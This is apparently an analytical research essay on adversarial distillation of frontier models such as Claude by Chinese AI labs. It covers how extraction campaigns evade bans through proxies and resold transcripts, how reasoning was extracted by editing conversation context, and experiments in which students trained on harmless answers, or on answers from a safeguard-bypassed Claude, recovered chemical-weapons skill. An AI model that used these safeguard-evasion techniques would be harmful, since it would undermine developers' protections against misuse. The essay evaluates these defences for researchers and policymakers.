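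Anthropic's ban on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts slowed Alibaba only briefly, because Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Imitators can switch teacher models just as quickly. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax was moving to a stronger model, but a laboratory that can switch within a day can presumably move to a less guarded model as fast.

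### Answers bought from resellers

Some imitators can obtain Claude's outputs without accounts of their own, through proxy services that sell access in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially. These services open accounts elsewhere, often with false identities or stolen cards, and pass their customers' requests through them. Many keep copies of the exchanges without the customers' knowledge, and some sell the copies.

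SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors and used them for distillation, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect exchanges with those models, which seems reasonable, since MiniMax would otherwise have little reason to exclude its own.

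Blocking a laboratory's own accounts does not stop it from buying transcripts of Claude's answers that someone else obtained, perhaps months earlier. Anthropic can close the proxy's account, but the stored copies remain on sale.

A task restriction affects resold transcripts because it changes the answer the first customer receives. If Fable refuses to write an attack program for a proxy's customer, the transcript the reseller sells contains only the refusal. Someone with unrestricted access could still leak answers that the restriction would block. Anthropic reports that it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners.

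A laboratory that buys transcripts can't control what users asked, so it may not find enough material if it wants thousands of solutions to hacking challenges. For everyday programming, this lack of control may be a benefit, because real users bring a wider range of problems than a laboratory would think to invent.

### The warning from three US agencies

In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

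The agencies found that when a provider blocks one route to a model, the imitators' software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud company or a service that resells access to many models. They also found that imitators check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. One reader of the June essay on Fable's silent safeguards had predicted that Chinese developers would study weakened answers and learn to discard them. The agencies' account suggests that imitators were already routinely running the checks needed to do this.

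Even so, the agencies recommend that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to reduce what the distillers gain. This could still help, since checks cost money and will not catch every altered answer. But it would work worst for tasks like Zhipu's, where the flag immediately shows whether a solution is right. Altered answers could also reach people who have nothing to do with distillation, such as Moonshot's customers, who were reading Claude's answers without knowing it.

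The agencies also report in their advisory that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model, which complicates the story of Fable's success. The skills they list, across all the models Moonshot used, are software engineering, mathematics and training methods, with no mention of cybersecurity. If they are right, Moonshot was learning from Fable's permitted answers in the same year that another laboratory gave up on the restricted ones. However, Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes requests mostly to Opus models and does not mention data extraction from Fable.

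Permitted answers may also teach a model some of the restricted skill. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Anthropic did not name the other US laboratory whose model solved Zhipu's hacking challenges, but the agencies' claim makes OpenAI a likely candidate.

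The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say it collected outputs between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek has also disputed an earlier version of the charge. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data would have contained some AI-written text.

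Others in the Chinese industry have come closer to conceding that companies there rely on distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation of this kind is widespread. CNAS adds that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they put in all this effort and gained nothing. This evidence suggests that the practice is common and useful, but it doesn't show how much of any model's ability comes from it.

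### What fell by 90 to 99%

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%, based on what it called early evidence. It also described this as a cut of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". Both figures refer only to reasoning tokens. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company says that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before.

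Counting reasoning tokens is sensible because they are what imitators want most. But an imitator who gets no reasoning may still get the final answers and a summary of the reasoning, and can train on both. The count also measures what went into the student models' training sets, not what the models learned from it, and Anthropic did not have those models to test.

Most of the new measures are not output restrictions. The fullest account outside Anthropic, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

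The first layer controls who can use stored reasoning and how. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" rule stops API accounts from editing the messages, tools or instructions around a piece of Claude's reasoning partway through a conversation. Imitators had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The rule first covered new accounts on several models, then every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. Only the organisation that sent a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it, which should make resold transcripts less valuable. None of these limits changes Claude's answers to ordinary requests.

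The second layer is an output restriction. A two-stage classifier screens for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The rate can be this low because the classifier targets a particular way of asking that honest users seldom have reason to use. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

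The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening usage limits and charging for refused requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting.

None of these measures withholds answers on a subject such as cybersecurity or AI development. The 90 to 99% figure applies to the combination of account controls, technical limits and one kind of output restriction, so it is not evidence that task restrictions work.

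The figure also counts only the extraction Anthropic detects. Claude is available through cloud companies too, and CNAS points out that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their requests and answers with the companies that make the models. If distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning where Anthropic could see it, and now extract 5 there and 20 where it can't, Anthropic would record a 95% fall, but the true fall would be 75%.

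The number could also fall because each attempt now succeeds less often, or because the imitators have switched to another source. An imitator whose attempts succeed less often has to pay for many more of them, but one that has switched may have lost very little. Zhipu's attempt to collect Fable's cybersecurity answers would have appeared in such a count as a fall of nearly 100%, at a time when Zhipu was collecting solutions from another company's model.

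许 reports Anthropic's warning that one company's defences may be wasted if distillers can move to less protected models. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider that needs the money more, or worries less about distillation, has a reason to accept that traffic.

At least one major competitor has since tightened its defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, highlights that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This result covers one method of attack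 on one newer model and, like Anthropic's figure, concerns reasoning rather than any particular subject.

Even if every US laboratory adopted such measures, developers could still distil capabilities from other models. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can restrict the outputs of a model that other people run on their own computers. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer's model has learned a skill from a US model, others can distil it freely from that developer's model.

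### How much is 1% of 151 million?

The campaigns were so large that even a 99% reduction could leave a useful amount of data. Across all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million. A 90% reduction would leave 15.1 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed in February to three companies combined. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the fall in reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

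Published experiments have used far less data. Jiang's student models learned from 10,000 prompts, so 1.5 million exchanges would be 150 times as many. Libon and colleagues used 5,231. Anthropic has said that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

Those two academic experiments trained small models on short problems, so a comparison with a large model is also useful. CNAS reports Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. At that length, 1.5 million exchanges, or 1% of the exchanges Alibaba collected, would contain 14 to 38 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, put the entire supervised fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1, one of the best-known models of 2025, at 6.4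 billion tokens, so 1% of Alibaba's exchanges would be two to six times as large.

The comparison somewhat overstates how useful the exchanges are to the imitator. Many are repetitive or fail to solve the problem, and others were used for grading and cleaning. R1 also learned a great deal through reinforcement learning, which the 6.4 billion tokens do not include, and a model built for long practical tasks in 2026 probably needs more data than R1 did. The number of outputs only partly determines a student model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions the computing power available for training.

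Losing 99% of the data would still hurt an imitator. Extra examples usually bring smaller and smaller gains, but even the hundredth million are worth something. Performance on rare and difficult tasks would suffer most, because a sample a hundredth of the size contains far fewer of them. If the data shrank because fewer attempts succeeded, collecting the original amount would take up to 100 times as many attempts, and the imitator would have to pay for many of the refusals.

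### Do open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity?

If restricting cybersecurity answers held imitators back, their models should be further behind in cybersecurity than in other subjects. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best of these come from Chinese companies.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a lag about twice as long for cybersecurity. At first sight, this difference fits the idea that restricting a model's outputs on certain tasks slows other models' learning of those tasks.

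The two lags come from different tests and different dates. Raschka used general benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis as of 3 December, while Epoch's estimate dates from 16 October. One strong open-weight release in the seven weeks between those dates could have shortened the overall lag by months.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. An open-weight model that is three points behind has a three-month lag in a subject where the leading models' scores rise by one point a month, but a six-month lag where they rise by half a point. A longer lag in cybersecurity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are missing more of the skill.

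The timing is another reason for caution. With a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models in October matched closed models from March or April, but Fable 5 and its classifiers came out only in June. The open-weight models that Epoch could test in October had probably taken much of their training data from earlier teacher models, so Fable's restriction had had little time to affect them.

Chinese companies may also have put more effort into programming and mathematics than into hacking because those skills are easier to sell. CNAS describes a similar ambiguity in Chinese models coming closer to US ones on software engineering tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because engineering skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese developers spent their limited computing power on engineering. Performance also depends heavily on the developer. By Raschka's figures, the best American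 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind overall, twice as far as Kimi.

A better comparison would track how far the same set of models lagged in cybersecurity and in general ability, starting well before June 2026, to see whether the difference between the two lags grew after the restrictions began. Even that would not separate the effect of restricting outputs from the effects of other changes in the same months, including the account bans and the new limits on reasoning.

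Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of distillation's benefit as the core question in the dispute. CNAS says that answering it directly would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor the data they collected. CNAS instead recommends controlled experiments on smaller models, but warns that the results may not fully carry over to the largest training runs.

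## Fine-tuning on harmless answers from a safeguarded model

A controlled experiment on smaller models can test whether they learn a withheld skill from the answers a developer permits, which the 2026 campaigns can't. Kaunismaa and colleagues published the most direct test so far in January 2026. They trained open-weight models on Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on chemical weapons tasks that Claude refuses. The best of these models closed about 39% of the gap between its score before training and the score of a Claude model with its safeguards bypassed. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so they were reporting a weakness in their employer's defences.

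### How the experiment worked

The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose harmless subjects close to the forbidden one, using a model to screen out any that might be directly useful for a weapon. They then put about 5,000 questions on the remaining subjects to Claude and saved the answers, which totaled 9.7 million tokens. A real imitator would have no reason to screen the subjects, but the screening meant that any gain on the forbidden tasks had to come from harmless answers.

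The four students were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The researchers used publicly available versions that no longer refuse requests, because a refusal would have looked like a lack of skill. They tested each student on eight tasks that had already been used to test Anthropic's classifiers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed served as a proxy for the unrestricted model. If the bypass had made Claude's answers worse, the measured gap would have been too small, and the students would have looked too good by comparison. But on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, Claude scored slightly higher with the bypass (2.85) than without it (2.75).

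Grading was difficult because a single wrong detail can ruin a long procedure. An older method counted how many expected technical keywords an answer contained. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, this count fell for only 10.5% of the altered answers. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each answer with fixed reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and give a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the references. This method caught about half of the planted mistakes. Its choice of the better of two answers matched that of human experts 88% of the time, compared with 75% for keywords and 72% for picking the longer answer.

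On one task, an extra 1,000 characters could have counted as recovering about 11% of the gap, even if the chemistry was no better. The researchers therefore steered all models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter.

### What the students recovered

Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap, at 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered the least, at 24.7%. Keyword counting would have given Llama 3.3 70B 61.5%, but the 38.8% figure is more trustworthy because keyword counting missed many mistakes.

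In the first control, students trained on their own answers improved only slightly or got worse. In the second, training Llama 3.3 70B on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks lowered its performance by 4.6% of the gap. One possible reason was that textbooks are not written as answers to questions, so the researchers turned the chapters into questions and answers and trained again. The result was −1.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

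To isolate the effect of the restriction, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers about chemical weapons, which they obtained by bypassing Claude's safeguards. This model recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for one trained on harmless answers collected in the same way. Withholding the forbidden answers therefore reduced the recovery by 17 percentage points, or about a third.

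This probably understates the restriction's effect somewhat. To avoid training on the test, the researchers removed every answer mentioning any substance in the eight tasks, but an imitator with unrestricted access could have asked about exactly those substances. Even so, an imitator would have gained much of the benefit under a restriction that blocked every forbidden answer.

### A better teacher, more data, a closer subject

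Each newer model from Anthropic and OpenAI was a better teacher for the same student. Fine-tuning on answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and on one task Llama scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus presumably had a larger lead over Llama before fine-tuning than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. If that lead was 1.8 times as large, Llama closed only about 39% of the gap to Claude 4 Opus, its actual teacher.

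So the share recovered may not have risen, and the newest model may have kept its lead. For a dangerous skill, though, the student's absolute performance matters more than that share. Fine-tuning on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved the student more on the forbidden tasks than fine-tuning on forbidden answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model less than a year older. An imitator who could wait for the next generation of teachers therefore lost no capability by being refused the previous generation's forbidden answers.

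The researchers trained students on up to 10,000 answers. Performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 answers, but on three tasks it kept improving up to 10,000. In a conference talk on the work, Kaunismaa and colleagues said a significant gain took about 1,000 examples. A large campaign could therefore still have enough data to learn a narrow skill like this one, even after the cut of up to 99% that Anthropic reports.

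The subject of the training answers strongly affected the results. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from several fields and tested it on the same eight forbidden tasks each time.

| Subject of the harmless answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|
| Same branch of chemistry, same kind of work | 33.7% |
| Same branch of chemistry, other laboratory work | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
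| Another branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| Another branch of chemistry, same kind of work | 7.4% |

The standard errors are between three and five points, so the difference between the top two rows could be chance. Biology looks more useful than it was because one of the eight tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological agent. Some of the remaining gains from distant subjects may come from skills that many sciences share, such as laboratory safety or checking the purity of a sample.

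Kaunismaa and colleagues find this fall-off somewhat promising for defenders, since a developer might need to withhold only the nearest subjects. But when they asked harmless questions in the nearest field to a version of Claude guarded by strict classifiers, it refused 99.92% of them. A company that sold such a model would turn away nearly every honest chemist in that field. The researchers still obtained 4,035 harmless answers from it, and a student trained on them recovered 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on answers from an unguarded Claude model.

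The permitted subject closest to cybersecurity is ordinary programming, which is one of the main things AI developers sell. Zhipu gave up on Fable's cybersecurity answers but could still have trained on its programming answers. We can't infer from the chemistry results how much hacking skill a model would have learned from those programming answers.

### New skill or old knowledge?

The students may have improved because they learned something new from Claude, such as how to plan a careful procedure, and applied it to the forbidden tasks. Or they may have already learned the relevant chemistry in pretraining, and fine-tuning only got them to use it, which researchers call elicitation.

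Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a precise version of this distinction. If training keeps a model close to its original state, its effect can be written as

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability after training. $E$ is low for answers that the training favours, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model to its original behaviour, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that the original model already assigns.

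Suppose a student gives the right method in 2% of its attempts. Those are odds of 1 to 49, so multiplying them by 49 raises the chance to 50%. A benchmark would show a large gain, although the student could produce the right method all along. If the original chance was one in a billion, training would need to multiply the odds by about a billion to reach the same 50%, and it would no longer be useful to describe this as amplifying existing behaviour. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can practically produce within a limited number of attempts. Making an answer within that range more likely is elicitation, and extending the range is creation. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on what the example answers contain.

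Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that scores before and after training cannot separate the two, because a hidden ability and a missing one look the same at the start. They propose to measure how much usable information the student absorbs:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

In this formula, $\ell_i$ is the student's loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished student's average loss on new examples. If a student's loss falls steadily from 3 bits per example to 1 over 10 examples, it has absorbed about 10 bits. If another student's loss takes 5,000 examples to fall by the same amount, that student has absorbed about 5,000 bits. The two students could have identical scores before and after training,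 but the first probably had the ability already. Donoway and colleagues note that somebody with few resources may therefore be able to bring out a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information.

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured scores instead of this quantity, so their controls have to serve as evidence. Several of them exclude simple explanations:

- **Repairing damage.** Removing a model's refusals can harm it, and fine-tuning might only undo the harm. But on the 20 harmless tasks, removing refusals had lowered Llama's score only from 0.87 to 0.81, and fine-tuning raised it to 1.41.
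- **Copying Claude's style.** Answers from other fields had much the same length and format as those from the nearest one, yet they taught the students far less.
- **Practice alone.** Students trained on their own answers got the same procedure and roughly the same amount of text, without the benefit.

None of these rules out the possibility that a good teacher brings out abilities the student already had. A student's own answers mostly repeat its usual habits, so training on them does little to favor a better answer that it produces once in 50 attempts. Training on Claude's answers could make that better answer more common even if they contained no facts new to the student. The textbooks don't settle the matter either, because they covered school and undergraduate chemistry, which a large model had very likely read in pretraining. They therefore tested whether additional basic chemistry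 helps, not whether advanced knowledge does.

Another test points towards elicitation. The researchers put between 3 and 50 of Claude's answers into Llama's prompt without training it. This recovered up to 17.5% of the gap, nearly half as much as fine-tuning. Llama's weights had not changed, so it must already have been capable of most of that improvement, apart from anything it picked up from the examples. The tasks that gained least from the examples were also among those that gained least from fine-tuning, which would make sense if both methods drew on the same knowledge. The "nearly half" figure is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different data and only one controlled for length.

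There is also some evidence that fine-tuning taught the student something new. For each of four tasks, the researchers checked whether 40 answers from before training and 40 from after contained a correct overall method. The share that did rose from 0% to 11% on one task, barely changed on two, and fell from 23% to 0% on the fourth, so fine-tuning also made the student lose something. The researchers conclude from the first result that harmless data can teach a student harmful facts it did not know. That may be right, but 40 attempts are too few to show that the student had never known the method. If it had used the method in 2% of its answers, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none in 40.

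When the researchers supplied the correct method in the prompt, the fine-tuned student generally used it as well as the untrained one, or better. This suggests that fine-tuning improved the student's skill at turning a known method into a detailed procedure more than its recall. The gains most likely come from a mix of better use of old knowledge and some transferable skill, with only a little from new facts. The experiment doesn't measure the proportions. A cleaner test would need students that certainly lacked the knowledge at the start.

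### Why imitation looked weaker in 2023

An older paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), seemed to show that imitation hardly worked. The researchers trained small models, the largest being Meta's open model LLaMA 13B, on ChatGPT's answers. Their broad training set contained up to 150 million tokens of conversations posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the training did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and its habit of writing lists, but not its accuracy.

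Training on a narrower dataset worked much better than training on broad conversations. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On that test, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before training and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow set raised LLaMA's score to 27, closing 64% of the gap, while training on broad conversations lowered it to 15.

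The old and new results both show that student models improve mainly on work close to what they trained on. Kaunismaa and colleagues used less than a tenth as many tokens as the 2023 broad set and got a far larger gain, because nearly all of their answers came from a field closely related to the one tested. Anyone who cites the 2023 paper as proof that distillation fails is relying on the results from its broad training set and ignoring those from its narrow one.

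The students also differ. Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many weights as LLaMA 13B and was trained on far more text. Gudibande and colleagues found that moving to a larger student helped more than adding imitation data, and they thought that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. If so, a student trained on more text has more to extract, and the same harmless answers become more useful to imitators each time somebody releases a stronger open model.

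Part of the contrast may come from the tests. Examples about other facts won't teach a student the answer to a short factual question. Writing a long procedure also requires order, detail and judgement, which a student can learn from examples on another subject. The 2023 students may also have lost points for giving chatty answers to short questions. In the chemistry experiment, the scores could instead be too high, because the grader was a model and could have given higher marks to fluent writing, as the human raters did in 2023. The controls for length and style reduce that risk, but some remains because the grader missed half of the planted mistakes.

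### Capabilities that no open model has yet

All four student models in the chemistry experiment probably had much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining. But a developer that restricts its newest model is often worried about a capability that no open model has in any form. The experiment's implications for that case depend on which explanation is right.

If the gains are mostly elicitation, harmless answers can't give a student a capability whose ingredients it lacks. The restriction would then work at first, but only because open models are too weak to benefit from the permitted answers. Once a new open model has learned the ingredients in pretraining, a few thousand harmless answers might bring out the capability, and the imitator could have saved those answers long before. The best open-weight models are about three months behind on general benchmarks, so the protection could be brief.

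If the gains are mostly transferable skill, permitted answers start to leak the capability as soon as the model is on sale. This seems most likely where the facts are public and reasoning about them is the hard part, as in much of software security. Where the capability depends on facts that are in neither public text nor the permitted answers, the student could not learn it under either explanation. In their talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in biology, which they say depends more on knowledge than chemistry does.

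### The missing 60%

The students failed to recover about 60% of the gap, and a developer might hope that this is what its restriction protects. Most of it probably isn't. The student trained on forbidden answers still missed 49% of the gap, while the comparable student trained on harmless ones missed 66%. Only 17 of those 66 points, about a quarter, came from withholding the forbidden answers. The other three quarters would have been missing anyway, because of the students' size, the amount of data or the way they were trained. (The removal of the tested substances from the forbidden answers means that the restriction's true share could be somewhat larger.)

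The results on harmless chemistry tasks support this. Llama's score rose from 0.81 to 1.41, while Claude scored 2.75, so Llama recovered 31% of the gap. It did no better on these tasks than on the forbidden ones, although the two sets are not exactly comparable.

The training was also modest by the standards of 2026. The researchers adjusted only a small low-rank add-on and used four to eight GPUs. They trained on 9.7 million tokens, well under 1% of the supervised fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not write long reasoning traces, so the students learned from finished answers alone. In a set of trials without length control, the result ranged from 30% to 44% depending on the choice of harmless questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues expect better data and reinforcement learning to raise the result further.

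Fine-tuning on permitted answers may be unable to close some of the gap. The smallest gains came mostly on tasks that depend on knowing the right overall method, and several tasks stopped improving after a few hundred examples. If a student model needs a particular fact that never appears in the permitted answers, more of them won't help. A laboratory could get the fact elsewhere, such as from another model or a specialist, but an amateur might not be able to.

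A recovered share of 39% also doesn't mean that the student can do 39% of what the teacher can. On the harmless tasks, expert-checked published procedures scored 4.6 on the same scale. The student's 1.41 was clearly better than a poor answer, but it may still have been too unreliable to use. Where one mistake spoils the result, a student could close much of the score gap without becoming dangerous, then become dangerous after a fairly small further gain.

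### Anthropic's claim about unrelated exchanges

In September 2026, Anthropic went further than the chemistry experiment and stated that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities through exchanges that contain little about those subjects. According to the company, general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task, so a student model that acquires it improves well beyond the tasks it trained on.

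This would be a serious problem for task restrictions, because no restriction on a subject can withhold general reasoning. But it is in tension with the chemistry experiment, where the benefit of training fell sharply between fields and even training on another branch of chemistry helped the student models little. Both findings can be true, because the student models of 2026 are stronger and imitators now train them on reasoning traces, which may carry over to other subjects better than finished answers do.

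Anthropic published the statement without naming the teacher or student models, or reporting the amount of data, the tests or the size of the gain. It also mentioned no control. Readers therefore can't tell whether the effect is a few points or most of the gap.

A less surprising explanation is also possible, because "little" could still mean many exchanges. If one in a thousand exchanges in Alibaba's campaign had concerned biology, that would be 151,000, about 30 times the whole training set that Kaunismaa and colleagues used. A student could learn a great deal of biology directly from those, without carrying over reasoning from other subjects.

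Claude's safeguards do not pass to a distilled model, so the model may also be more dangerous than Claude simply because it is willing to answer. To show that distillation made the model more capable, Anthropic would have to compare it before and after training, with refusals removed in both cases. Anthropic may have done so, but the statement does not include this comparison.

Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, because it is asking governments and other companies to help stop it. But the claim also implies that Anthropic's own task restrictions are less effective than they appear. Zhipu failed to get past the cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5, but if the claim is right, an imitator could still gain some cybersecurity skills from answers that the classifier was never meant to block.

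## Students of a teacher from which a capability was removed

The students in the chemistry experiment closed about 40% of the gap partly because they had already learned a great deal of chemistry in pretraining. A student that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge, so all its capabilities must come from its training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained such students on the outputs of a teacher that no longer showed a certain capability. The students learned the teacher's visible behaviour, but the hidden capability was much harder to restore in them than in the teacher. This is the strongest experimental evidence that withholding a capability can keep a student from learning it.

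### Hiding a capability, then distilling

Unlearning means training a model until it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. Current methods mostly hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. A little further training on the subject usually brings it back, and researchers use this as a test called a relearning attack.

Lee and colleagues worked with small models that they had pretrained themselves, so they knew exactly what each one had read. A model with 100 million weights read a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the capability to remove. A model with 300 million weights learned arithmetic and had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The procedure had three steps:

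1. Train the model to give useless answers on the unwanted subject. In one version, it learns to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it meets Korean or a multiplication problem, while a second term in the loss protects its other answers.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. Run the original pretraining text, including the unwanted subject, through this suppressed teacher, and train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token.

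In arithmetic, the first step cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

The researchers then attacked both teacher and student by training them on the unwanted subject for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever worked best for the attacker. The suppressed teacher recovered quickly, while the student recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a comparison model pretrained on text without the subject. No method could be expected to do much better than that, because the comparison model had no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover.

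The student's resistance to relearning depended on how well unlearning had worked on the teacher. After a different unlearning method, the arithmetic teacher scored 7% on multiplication and division but only 62% on addition and subtraction. Its student resisted relearning less well, though still better than the teacher did.

### The same outputs from different starting weights

Lee and colleagues also tested how much of this protection comes from the student's starting weights. They used the comparison model, which had never learned Korean, as the teacher for two students. One student started from random weights and the other from the original model, which knew Korean. After training, both gave almost exactly the same outputs as the teacher. But in a relearning attack, the student that had once known Korean learned it far faster than the other. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

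The teacher in this experiment had no Korean ability, so it could not pass any on to the student. The student still kept the Korean ability it already had.

Random weights are expensive, because the student needs as many training steps as the original pretraining run took. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly damages the suppressed model before retraining it:

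$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is fully random. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but required more retraining. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

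The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but other methods balanced resistance to relearning against general ability about as well. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 55% to 49% with $\alpha=0.25$, and to 25% with $\alpha=0.6$, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

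The likely reason is that Gemma was retrained on too little text. The retraining used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. In the small models, recovering from $\alpha=0.6$ took 20 to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, which a large developer could afford.

### Why an imitator's student is different

Lee and colleagues considered developers who distil their own models and control every step. An imitator controls only the student's side of the process and would make nearly the opposite choices.

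A developer training a student on the teacher's outputs has no reason to damage its own model first, so it would choose $\alpha=0$ in the formula above. Its student therefore resembles the one that had once known Korean. A capable open model has already been trained on a large amount of public text about programming and computer security, and it does not lose what it learned from that text because the teacher's outputs leave out hacking.

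The imitator also chooses the training data. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the student was trained on Korean text paired with the teacher's useless probabilities, which made it bad at Korean. But an imitator who asks about hacking and gets a refusal can delete the refusal and use training data on hacking from other sources, such as published code or another company's model, as Zhipu did.

This amounts to a relearning attack with much more training data. The attack on the Korean students used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean the original model was trained on. The comparison model would presumably learn Korean too if somebody trained it on a billion tokens. Resistance in these tests means relearning a subject takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. That training could be expensive for a rare skill with little public training material, but not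 for most programming skills.

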